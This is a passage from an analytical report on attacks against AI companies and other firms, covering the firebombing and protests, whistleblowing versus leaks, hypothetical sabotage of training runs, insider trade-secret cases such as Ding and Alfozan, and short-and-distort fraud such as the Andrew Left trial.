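Such a count depends heavily on what it includes. A count of police responses would include the firebombing, the gunfire and the South Korean threat. A count of cases that led to arrests would include two of the three, and a count of cases charged as deliberate attacks would include only one. A count by location could record the firebombing as two attacks, because Moreno-Gama allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters. Threats are even harder to compare from year to year, because the number depends on how many messages a company reads and how many it reports. If a developer starts forwarding more chatbot conversations to the police, recorded threats will rise even if users are no angrier.

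Residents who persuade a council to refuse planning permission for a data centre may cost the developer far more than a burnt gate would, but they have used a lawful process. Many of them object to noise, water use or electricity bills and have no particular opinion about AI. A figure for blocked or delayed projects measures political opposition. A count of attacks should include arson at a building site but not a packed public meeting. Combining political opposition with attacks would make violence look common and treat neighbours as suspects.

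### Groups that oppose AI and reject violence

The groups closest to Moreno-Gama's stated cause condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of advanced AI, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its forum. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web adds that a moderator had warned him that he could be removed for advocating violence.

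Both groups had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the accused. PauseAI's statement is nonetheless fairly specific, and it discloses that the group had noticed one doubtful message in two years, a detail that a group concerned only with its image might have left out. Such a message is about as little help in predicting an attack as the lateness and quarrels that preceded many cases of insider sabotage. The unmistakable warning, a document that the district attorney called a manifesto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reached other people on the day of the attack.

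Some people hold the rhetoric partly responsible. Altman wrote after the firebombing that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and asked for calmer language about AI. The Next Web argues that safety groups face a tension between conveying an urgent danger and avoiding language that pushes vulnerable people to act. This concern has some merit, because a person who hears that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone may draw a conclusion the speaker never intended.

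But this argument is weaker than it seems, because the same warnings reach a very large number of people, and nearly all of them respond by reading more, writing to a politician or doing nothing. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it also does harm. Getting from "AI may cause extinction" to "somebody should kill a chief executive" requires further premises that the groups reject, including that killing is permissible and that it would make anyone safer. The company could appoint a new chief executive, its rivals would carry on, and the public would probably associate the cause with murder. Campaigners therefore have strong practical reasons to oppose violence, as well as moral ones.

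Protest can also break the law without being an attack in the sense used here. People who sit down in front of an office door commit an offence in many places, but they usually do it openly, accept arrest and disrupt the company for only a morning. Such civil disobedience would become a serious incident only if it caused major disruption or injury.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

Insiders can also act on conviction, and they have options that outsiders lack. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a regulator, a journalist or the public. It may break a confidentiality agreement, but it isn't an attack, because its purpose is to inform people and it can do that without damaging anything. The standard classifications that Homoliak and colleagues describe work poorly here because they would group Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's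 internal documents to American regulators and the press in 2021, with Davis Lu, the saboteur at Eaton.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The employees also accepted that anyone raising such a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

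That last condition matters because it separates a memo showing that a company ignored a failed safety test, which is evidence of the danger, from the model weights, which are not. Publishing the weights would give everyone the supposedly dangerous model. An insider might still publish them out of a sincere belief that powerful AI should belong to the public. Although the insider would be acting from conviction, the leak would still be a serious incident, because nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them.

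| What someone who objects to a model does | What it is | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Resigns and criticises the company | Lawful dissent | No |
| Reports a failed safety test to a regulator | Whistleblowing | No |
| Gives a journalist an internal memo about the test | Whistleblowing, possibly in breach of contract | Rarely |
| Blocks the office door for a morning | Civil disobedience | No |
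| Publishes the model weights | A leak of a major secret | Yes |
| Corrupts a training run | Sabotage | Yes, if the damage is major |
| Firebombs an executive's house | Violence | Yes |

The third row is marked "rarely" because a memo containing evidence of danger can also explain how the company achieved a research breakthrough. The journalist's readers will then include the company's competitors, and the loss may be major whatever the source intended. Legal protection for such a source varies from place to place.

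An insider's account of their own actions is weak evidence either way. Nickolas Sharp called himself a whistleblower while planting false stories about a theft he had committed. A real whistleblower may look like a thief at first, since both copy files they are not supposed to take. What the insider copied and where they sent it are better evidence.

### Damaging a model to prevent harm

The hardest case is an engineer who believes a model is dangerous, has warned managers without success, and destroys the model or ruins its training. This is sabotage from conviction as defined here, whether or not it could ever be justified.

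The argument for sabotaging an AI model is that if the model would kill large numbers of people, ruining its training run does trivial harm by comparison. Most of us would admire somebody who broke a machine to stop it from crushing a crowd. But the machine's danger is obvious to anyone, while experts who have studied the same model may disagree about how dangerous it is. Sabotage may also fail to remove the danger, because the company may have copies and competitors may be building something similar. Secretly tampering with a model may even make it less safe by making it harder to test.

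Leaving the decision to individuals also creates a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that a model is safe, that 100 employees are each able to destroy it, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that they must. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them destroys it is about 63%, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Colleagues who discuss the decision will correct some of these mistakes, but they may also persuade each other of new ones.

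The curse applies to any action that one person can take alone, including a leak, but a mistaken warning is easier to correct because other people can examine the evidence and decide that the whistleblower was wrong. An employee who uses the company's emergency stop is not a saboteur either, even if the alarm is false, because the company gave them that decision to make.

No sabotage of this kind at an AI developer appears to be publicly documented as of early December 2026. The nearest case is Tian Keyu's at ByteDance, but even by his own account he was objecting to a colleague's use of shared processors, not to a dangerous model. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that an OpenAI engineer's trial is set for 20 January, but the engineer is accused of eavesdropping, which does not damage a model.

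The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that there have been none. Sabotaged training can look like ordinary failure, and a company that found a saboteur might not disclose it. An insider who wanted publicity for a cause would eventually have to claim responsibility, as the person who wrote "Your Last Warning" did, but one who only wanted the model to fail would have good reason to stay silent.

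## Rivalry between companies, states and careers

Rivalry is harder to record as a motive than grievance or conviction because it often involves two parties who want different things. A company or government wants an advantage over a competitor, while an engineer who copies files for it may want a salary, shares in a start-up, status or the satisfaction of serving a country.

Suppose an engineer sells a stolen chip design to a state-owned manufacturer. An analyst who looks at the engineer will record the motive as financial gain, and one who looks at the manufacturer will record it as espionage. Both are right, but a dataset that mixes their answers can't show how many thieves acted out of loyalty and how many for money.

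### Coding the actor and the beneficiary

The remedy is to code each case twice, once for the actor and once for the intended beneficiary. For the actor, the analyst records what the person expected to get, using only evidence about that person, such as payments, job applications and messages. For the beneficiary, the analyst records whom the act was meant to help and whether that party paid for the theft, knowingly accepted the files or did nothing. The analyst records no motive for a beneficiary that did nothing, because it isn't responsible for what the thief hoped to achieve.

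Each entry also needs to be labeled as proved, alleged or unknown. Evidence about one party should not fill a gap in the record of the other. If a ministry profits from a theft, that does not show that the thief acted out of patriotism. Nor does a thief's hope of pleasing a ministry show that the ministry sponsored the theft.

*Spotlight On* (2013), by Collins, Spooner and colleagues, describes two offences in American law that are defined partly by whom the theft would benefit. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Theft of trade secrets requires only an intended economic benefit to anyone other than the owner. Neither offence depends on why the thief wanted to help, so a conviction can establish the intended beneficiary without establishing the motive.

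### CERT's study of foreign beneficiaries

In *Spotlight On*, another CERT study, Collins and colleagues searched the centre's database of more than 700 insider cases for those in which someone used computers to steal intellectual property from an organisation in the United States for the benefit of a foreign one. They left out classified and export-controlled information and found 29 cases.

More than 70% of the thieves were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% in cases where the beneficiary was domestic. At least 25 of the 29 cases involved full-time employees, and in ten the insider's job title included "senior" or "manager". In the cases where the researchers knew the method, no insider had used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. In 17 of the 21 cases with information on access, the insider had an authorised account, though six of those accounts did not cover the stolen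 material. The insider had planned the theft in 26 cases, and most insiders acted shortly before leaving.

Nearly all of these insiders wanted to give a competitor a business advantage or start a business of their own. The study doesn't tabulate what they personally received, but its case summaries give some idea. A foreign company paid one research engineer more than $150,000 over more than five years for secrets worth an estimated $45 million or more, roughly 300 times what he received. A product engineer at a car company used stolen designs to help him find work with competitors. Another insider, who was disgruntled with his employer, sold its secrets for cash on more than 15 trips.

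Collins and colleagues divide the cases by who influenced whom. In 11 cases, the insider approached the foreign organisation, hoping for personal gain or a job, and got no apparent help with the theft. The other 18, nearly two-thirds of the sample, count as "externally influenced". The foreign organisation made the first contact and supplied money or technical means in only six of these. In the remaining 12, it knew something of what the insider was doing, but nobody could tell who had approached whom. The evidence of recruitment from abroad is therefore strong in about a fifth of the sample.

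The study also suggests that some insiders felt more loyal to their country of birth than to their employer. That is plausible, but the figures only record whether the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth, which was true in 16 of the 18 externally influenced cases and five of the other 11. People who want to start a company or change jobs often look where they speak the language and know people, even without any patriotic feeling.

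These figures also don't show how likely a foreign-born engineer is to steal, because the study, like CERT's work on sabotage, has no comparison group. The researchers chose cases because they had a foreign beneficiary, so we should expect many of the thieves to have foreign ties. The database draws on court documents, Justice Department press releases and news stories, so it will reflect whatever prosecutors were looking for at the time.

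### Linwei Ding and Google

The case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, changed considerably between the Justice Department's press release and the final judgment. The release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, describes trial evidence that Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's custom AI chips and the hardware and software that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

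Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China (2026) describes him pitching to investors in Beijing that November, hoping to become a successful entrepreneur. He resigned from Google soon afterwards.

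The alleged links to the Chinese state were less direct. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai for attracting skilled people, known as a "talent plan", and wrote that he planned to help China reach computing power "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also said he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

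In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026).

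Well before the trial, Judge Chhabria had allowed the espionage charges to go ahead but found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing", as PYMNTS reported. Ding's talent-plan application is weak evidence of patriotism, because anyone applying for a government's money will explain how the government stands to gain. The thefts also began more than a year before he applied. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, point to timing and even Ding's ineptitude as weaknesses in the proof of intent. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

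Ding was acquitted of espionage because prosecutors failed to prove what he intended or knew about who would benefit from the theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates the acquittal by attributing it to their failure to prove that he was working for China. They did not have to prove that, because Chhabria had already ruled, as Courthouse News reported, that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

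Another court reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, sent the company's turbine secrets to himself and a partner in China while building two turbine-parts businesses there. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict, holding that the evidence was sufficient to show that he intended to benefit a foreign government or one of its instruments. The defendants in both cases had businesses to build, and it would be reasonable to assign them the same motive, but the results differed because of what prosecutors could prove about the beneficiary.

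In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions don't undo the acquittal, since a government can impose them without having to convince a jury.

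The January press release still describes the theft as for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. A dataset compiled from such releases would still list Ding as a state-linked spy unless someone had corrected the entry.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

The dispute between xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and OpenAI involves no foreign state. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot, sold about $7 million of his xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI for OpenAI.

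That September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached Li and other staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it dealt largely with the departing employees' conduct and included too little about OpenAI's own, but she allowed xAI to amend it. Neither lawsuit is known to have reached a verdict, so the claims against Li and OpenAI are treated here as allegations.

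The February ruling separates an employee's conduct from a new employer's. Companies routinely hire people who know about a competitor's work. If Li did take files, he may have wanted to impress OpenAI, keep a record of his own work or have the files in case they became useful. OpenAI would be a sponsor only if it asked for the files or knowingly used them. Its gain from the hire doesn't show whether it did so, because it would also gain from hiring a good engineer who brought no files.

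### The recording device at OpenAI

The engineer arrested in October 2026 over a recording device at OpenAI is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the Justice Department alleges that on about 30 September, staff found an audio recorder with encrypted contents hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. It also alleges that cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

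The arrested employee faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The charge does not require prosecutors to explain what the recordings were for, and they do not explain it in the complaint, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). But in the announcement of the arrest, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI's director called protecting such technology a counterintelligence priority. Anyone who read only the headline and these remarks would probably conclude that Saudi Arabia had placed a spy in OpenAI.

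In later filings, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan for a job on a planned AI initiative and told him in May that "Saudi needs you more" than the United States. He allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also said the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his bail. A Saudi military official allegedly bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

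All this was evidence about whether he would flee. The judge, Alex Tse, found a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court and ordered him held, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A wealthy government's willingness to bring a defendant home bears directly on that risk, but it is much weaker evidence of why the engineer would have hidden a recorder. AI engineers regularly get job offers, and governments often help citizens arrested abroad, although an offer to fund bail is unusual. If a British engineer had discussed a job in London with a minister, few people would assume that the recordings were for Britain.

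On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence motion said that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets or for speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, though the bail decision did not clear Alfozan.

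The next day, prosecutors asked for his return to custody, as reported in Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Prosecutors said in their motion that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations. Many may contain trade secrets, and at least one involved representatives of a foreign government. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. A hearing on the motion was due on 3 December.

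If true, those allegations strengthen the case for calling this a serious incident, because recordings of dozens of executive conversations are more likely to include a major secret than a single device that staff found within days. Sorted transcripts would also suggest that he meant to use the material, but not how. He could have wanted to sell it, to arrive at a new job well informed, to learn about his own prospects at OpenAI or to expose something he thought was wrong. The talks about a job in Saudi Arabia make a career motive somewhat more likely, but no filing appears to allege that he sent anyone there a recording or that anyone asked for one. The coding should not depend on his nationality, but it could change with evidence of a request, a transfer or a payment.

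| Person | Actor's motive | Intended beneficiary | Beneficiary's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Success of his own start-up, on strong trial evidence | His company; benefit to the Chinese state not proved | No state sponsorship shown |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | Probably the growth of his own businesses | His businesses and a foreign government or its instrument, the latter proved | State sponsorship not required for conviction |
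| Xuechen Li | Career, alleged | OpenAI, alleged | Alleged and denied; complaint dismissed with leave to amend |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Do rivals also sabotage each other?

Rivals do sabotage each other, but few cases have been proved. In 2019 a British court jailed Daniel Kaye for attacks that flooded the Liberian telephone company Lonestar with internet traffic and disrupted its service. The National Crime Agency said that a senior official at Cellcom, a competing network, had hired him on a monthly retainer. Kaye sought direct gain, while the official presumably wanted Cellcom to win Lonestar's customers.

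In an earlier American case, prosecutors in 2004 charged Jay Echouafni, who ran a business selling satellite-television equipment, with paying people to knock competitors' websites offline. He fled before trial, so the case against him never reached a verdict.

Careers can produce the same behaviour on a smaller scale. In 2010 a hidden camera caught Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, spoiling the cell cultures of a doctoral student in his laboratory, and he admitted it. The student had wondered for weeks whether she was making mistakes. Bhrigu said he had been under internal pressure and had hoped to slow her work.

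States have gone much further. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially accepted responsibility.

No AI developer appears to have been caught sabotaging another. Nobody has a good count of such cases in other industries either, so the rate is unknown. CERT found 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries in a single country's records, while courts in any one country have proved only a few cases of sabotage against one company on behalf of another. Part of the gap may exist because sabotage is harder to recognise than a stolen design that turns up in a competitor's product. In one of CERT's cases, an insider was caught partly because the foreign company's technology had improved too quickly. But companies also have good reasons to prefer theft.

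### Why a laggard steals and a leader might sabotage

Suppose one developer is 12 months ahead of another. If the laggard steals research that saves it nine months of work, the gap falls to three months. To close the gap by the same amount, sabotage would have to set the leader back nine months, and it would not improve the laggard's own models. In a field of five companies, sabotaging one would also help the three that took no part, while only the saboteur would risk prosecution.

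The leading company has less to learn from a rival that is a year behind, but delaying that rival by three months would extend the lead by three months. The same reasoning applies to a state that is ahead and fears being overtaken. It fits Stuxnet fairly well, since two countries with far more advanced technology had nothing to gain from copying Iran's centrifuges.

This reasoning has several weaknesses. One is that a company can be ahead overall but behind on something that matters. Ticketmaster dominated American ticketing when its employees used stolen passwords to get into a smaller competitor's systems. In 2020 it agreed to pay a $10 million criminal fine for the intrusions. A leading AI developer could likewise want a competitor's method for making models cheaper to run, or just to know how close the competitor is.

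A laggard may also turn to sabotage if it can't use what it steals. Files about training on a hundred thousand chips are of limited value to a country that can't buy the chips. If that country also believes the leader is about to gain a decisive military advantage, delaying the leader may look like its only option. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it achieving dominance. On that view, the state that is falling behind has the strongest reason to sabotage, which is the opposite of the simple model's prediction. No state is publicly known to have wrecked another's training run, so the argument remains untested.

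The model also leaves out the person who carries out the act. A thief can take files to a new job or, like Ding, use them in a pitch to investors. A saboteur gains nothing to offer a future employer, who would have a reason not to hire them. An ambitious engineer may therefore steal without a sponsor, as 11 of CERT's insiders did, but will usually need to be paid to sabotage an employer for a competitor's benefit. If nobody paid the saboteur, a grievance or a strongly held belief is the more likely motive.

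## False claims spread to profit from a falling share price

Someone who has bet against a company's shares can profit the same day the price falls, while a rival that damages the company has to wait for customers to switch. The person betting also needs neither access to the company's systems nor a business in the industry. One way to make the price fall is to spread a lie that investors will believe. Since at least 2000, American authorities have brought cases against people who tried this.

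### How a fall in the price pays

Short selling, the oldest way to bet on a falling share price, means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. For example, a trader borrows 100 shares priced at $100 each and sells them for $10,000. If the price falls to $80, the trader buys 100 shares for $8,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $2,000, less fees. If the price instead rises to $130, buying the shares back costs $13,000 and the trader loses $3,000. The potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can rise.

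A put option limits the loss. It gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. If the right to sell at $95 costs $2 a share, a trader can cover 100 shares for $200. If the price then falls to $80, the right is worth $15 a share, and the trader has turned $200 into $1,500. If the price stays above $95, the trader loses the $200. A call option is a right to buy at a fixed price, and it pays when the share price rises. Options with only a few days left tend to be cheap because the price has little time to move, so they are attractive to somebody who has reason to think it will move soon.

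Neither bet depends on why the price fell or how long it stays down. A trader can profit as much from a rumour that investors believe for twenty minutes as from a real bankruptcy filing, provided they close the bet before the price recovers.

### What separates fraud from honest criticism

Short selling is legal in the United States, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, says it makes shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. Activist short sellers research a company, bet against it, publish a critical report and profit if other investors agree. Some of these reports expose fraud. In 2020 Hindenburg Research bet against the truck maker Nikola and accused its founder, Trevor Milton, of deceiving investors. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022, but he received a presidential pardon in 2025.

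In a "short and distort" scheme, someone bets that a share price will fall and then spreads false or misleading claims to make it fall. Honest short sellers who publish criticism have the same motive, since they also profit when people react and the price drops, but they don't deceive those people. The accuracy of a claim doesn't show whether the seller was honest, because an honest seller can be badly wrong and a dishonest one can be right by luck. An analyst therefore has to establish deceit before coding a short seller's publication as an attack for indirect profit, or the dataset will fill with ordinary financial criticism.

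Companies under criticism have an obvious reason to blur the distinction between false claims and honest criticism. *SEC Enforcement Actions and Issuer Litigation*, a 2013 review by Walker and Forbes, two lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes one such case. In May 2002, the fund manager David Einhorn told a conference that he had bet against Allied Capital, a listed investment company, and that it overvalued many of its investments. Allied persuaded the SEC to investigate him, without specific evidence that he had done anything wrong, while he was sending the agency detailed letters about Allied's accounts. The SEC took no action against Einhorn. It then spent three years investigating Allied, which settled in 2007 without admitting or denying findings that its records did not fairly reflect the value of some of its holdings.

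### The American enforcement record

Walker and Forbes looked at about fifteen years of SEC actions and described three against people who spread false claims about companies whose shares they had sold short.

The clearest example is the Emulex hoax of August 2000. Mark Jakob, aged 23, had sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, at about $80 each. The price then rose above $113, and he faced a loss of more than $97,000. He posed as an Emulex representative and got Internet Wire, a press-release distributor where he had worked, to issue a statement that the SEC was investigating the company, its chief executive had resigned, and it would restate a profit as a loss. The shares dropped by $61.

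Jakob began the hoax as a way out of a losing trade. He made $54,000 on his short position and over $186,000 by buying Emulex shares while they were down and selling them after they recovered. Investigators who looked only for bets on a fall would have missed most of this profit.

Paul Berliner, a trader in New York, did much the same on a smaller scale in 2007. The investment firm Blackstone had agreed to buy Alliance Data Systems for $81.75 a share. Berliner sent other traders instant messages with a false rumour that the board was considering a lower price of $70, and within minutes he sold 10,000 shares short. The share price fell from around $77 to as low as $63.65, and he made a little over $25,000.

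Barry Minkow's campaign against the home builder Lennar was mainly extortion, which counts as direct gain under the two-question test. Minkow, who had already served time for an earlier fraud, ran a firm that claimed to expose corporate crime. In January 2009 it published "Top 10 Red Flags for Fraud at Lennar Corporation", and he and others kept up the accusations for about a year. In his guilty plea, Minkow admitted that the purpose was to push down Lennar's share price until the company paid cash and shares to his co-conspirator. He also sought indirect profit by trading Lennar's shares while he knew that his false report had led a law enforcement agency to open a criminal investigation of the company. A court ordered him to pay $583.6 million in restitution, far more than he is known to have made by trading.

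In 2015 the SEC charged James Craig, a trader in Scotland, over tweets from accounts he had set up in 2013 to resemble those of well-known short-selling firms. False reports of investigations cut the share price of Audience, a maker of audio chips, by 28% and that of the drug company Sarepta by 16%. Like Jakob, Craig bought shares after the falls and hoped to sell them on the rebound, but he made almost nothing.

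The second is Emmanuel Lemelson, a Greek Orthodox priest who ran a hedge fund and in 2014 bet against another drug company, Ligand. In 2018 the SEC accused him of making about $1.3 million through a scheme of false statements. A jury found in 2021 that three of his statements were untrue, including one about what Ligand's own investor-relations representative had told him, but it rejected the claim of a wider scheme. An appeals court upheld the result in 2023. The verdict was the most mixed of these cases, and the case is also the closest to ordinary activist research, because Lemelson published real reports under his own name.

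| Defendant and target | Date of claims | False or misleading claim | Trading profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Jakob, Emulex | 2000 | Investigation, resignation and restated earnings | About $241,000 | 44 months in prison, repayment and a penalty |
| Paul Berliner, Alliance Data Systems | 2007 | Lower takeover price | Over $25,000 | Settled without admission; barred from working with brokers or dealers |
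| Barry Minkow, Lennar | 2009 onwards | Accounting fraud and financial crime | Unknown | Five years in prison and $583.6 million in restitution |
| James Craig, Audience and Sarepta | 2013 | Investigations of both companies | Almost nothing | Charged in 2015 |
| Emmanuel Lemelson, Ligand | 2014 | Three untrue statements | $1.3 million alleged | $160,000 penalty |
| Andrew Left, many companies | 2018–2023 | His own positions and trading intentions | Over $21 million alleged, including bets on rising shares | Convicted on 13 of 17 counts in 2026 |

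Six defendants in 26 years is a small number for a market with thousands of listed companies. It is a minimum, because minor settlements are easy to overlook, and it covers only people whom American authorities took to court or charged. It leaves out traders who caused real damage, for instance by hacking a company, and the much larger business of hyping shares to sell them at a higher price. It also leaves out the short seller Anthony Elgindy, because the confidential information he got from an FBI agent and traded on was true. A judge sentenced him in 2006 to more than 11 years for crimes that included that trading.

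Companies can sue over false claims, but few do as well as Farmland Partners, which owns American farms. In 2018 a writer using the name Rota Fortunae published an article suggesting that the company might be close to insolvency, and its shares fell by 39% in a day. The company sued, and in 2021 the author, Quinton Mathews, who had bet against the shares, admitted that the article contained false statements and agreed to pay the company more than he had made. Walker and Forbes found that most companies struggled to prove their claims, ran into procedural barriers or lost to a free-speech defence, and that those that won settlements generally won modest ones.

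The list is probably short mainly because of the standard of proof. According to Walker and Forbes, the SEC acted only where clear evidence tied a short seller to demonstrably false statements meant to move the price. A forged press release easily meets that standard, but a slanted report full of insinuation rarely does, although it might do as much harm. The agency also has to be careful around the press. In 2006 it subpoenaed several journalists while investigating a research firm's alleged collusion with short sellers of Overstock.com, but it met fierce criticism and decided not to enforce the subpoenas.

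Defenders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers blamed the banks' collapse in 2008 partly on rumours and short selling, and the SEC announced a sweeping investigation. Industry groups defending short sellers later pointed out that no enforcement action had followed. This doesn't prove that there was no manipulation, as one group inferred, because a rumour passed by telephone leaves little evidence. But it is a reason to be cautious about blaming short sellers whenever a company's shares collapse.

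### United States v. Left

The trial of Andrew Left tested what happens when the published criticism may be true. Left founded Citron Research, a short-selling publication with a large social media following, and often appeared on financial television. His famous successes included a 2015 attack on Valeant Pharmaceuticals. In 2016 a Hong Kong tribunal banned him from trading there for five years over a 2012 report that called the Chinese property developer Evergrande insolvent. Evergrande later defaulted, and in 2024 Chinese regulators found that its main subsidiary had greatly inflated its revenue, although in years long after Left's report.

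American prosecutors charged Left in July 2024. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Andrew Left*, gives the profit alleged at that stage as at least $16 million. A judge refused to dismiss the indictment a year later, and the trial in Los Angeles took three weeks. On 1 June 2026 the jury convicted him of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him on four other counts, each concerning his trades in a single company.

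By then prosecutors put his profit between 2018 and 2023 at more than $21 million. They argued that he built up a position, published a dramatic claim with an extreme target price, and closed the position as soon as the market reacted, often at a price far from his target. He often used options that expired within days. He also placed orders in advance to trade against his own recommendation. In messages that the jury saw, he compared the business to taking "candy from a baby".

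Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) describes one example. On the morning of 8 January 2019, Andrew Left bet against Roku, which makes devices for streaming television, and then tweeted that it was "uninvestible". According to prosecutors, he then said he was "watching ROKU from the side", as though he had no money at stake, but he made $700,000 from the bet that day.

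Left also profited from a rising share price. In November 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he asked a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and suggested preparing an argument that investors had sold too much of the chip maker Nvidia. He bought shares or options that would gain if Nvidia rose, including call options that expired in three days. He then tweeted that Citron was buying and that the price, which was about $143.64, would reach $165 before it reached $120. Less than two hours later, with Nvidia at around $150, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000.

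The criminal case against the activist short seller Andrew Left did not depend on his research being untrue, the law firm Fenwick explains in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), and regulators eventually pursued some of the companies he had criticised. Prosecutors alleged that he was deceptive about his holdings, what he was about to do with them, and his independence from the hedge funds that allegedly paid him or traded alongside him. Fenwick considers this the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller on such a basis. The Justice Department's press release, *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, could give the wrong idea of the case, because it accuses Left of false and misleading statements about public companies and quotes a postal inspector who calls the scheme "Short-and-Distort".

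The $21 million is therefore a poor measure of profit from short and distort. It includes gains from rising prices, as with Nvidia, and everything else prosecutors attributed to the scheme, whether or not a given statement about a company was wrong. It is also unclear whether the total excludes his trades in the four companies on which the jury acquitted him.

### Is a quick exit a lie?

Left testified in his own defence that he believed every comment he had published about a company, and that no law set how long he had to hold a position after publishing. Outside the court, he called the case an attack on free speech. He also thought it inconceivable that he could have moved the share prices of such enormous companies.

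Before the trial, Left's lawyers argued to the court that forcing a commentator to announce his trading plans was compelled speech, which the First Amendment permits only in narrow circumstances. They also argued that nobody had lost property by fraud, because readers received the shares they bought or the money for those they sold. Prosecutors relied on the concept of a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. They argued that Left had no general duty to discuss his trading, but once he chose to talk about his positions, he had to give a complete account. The court accepted the prosecutors' argument.

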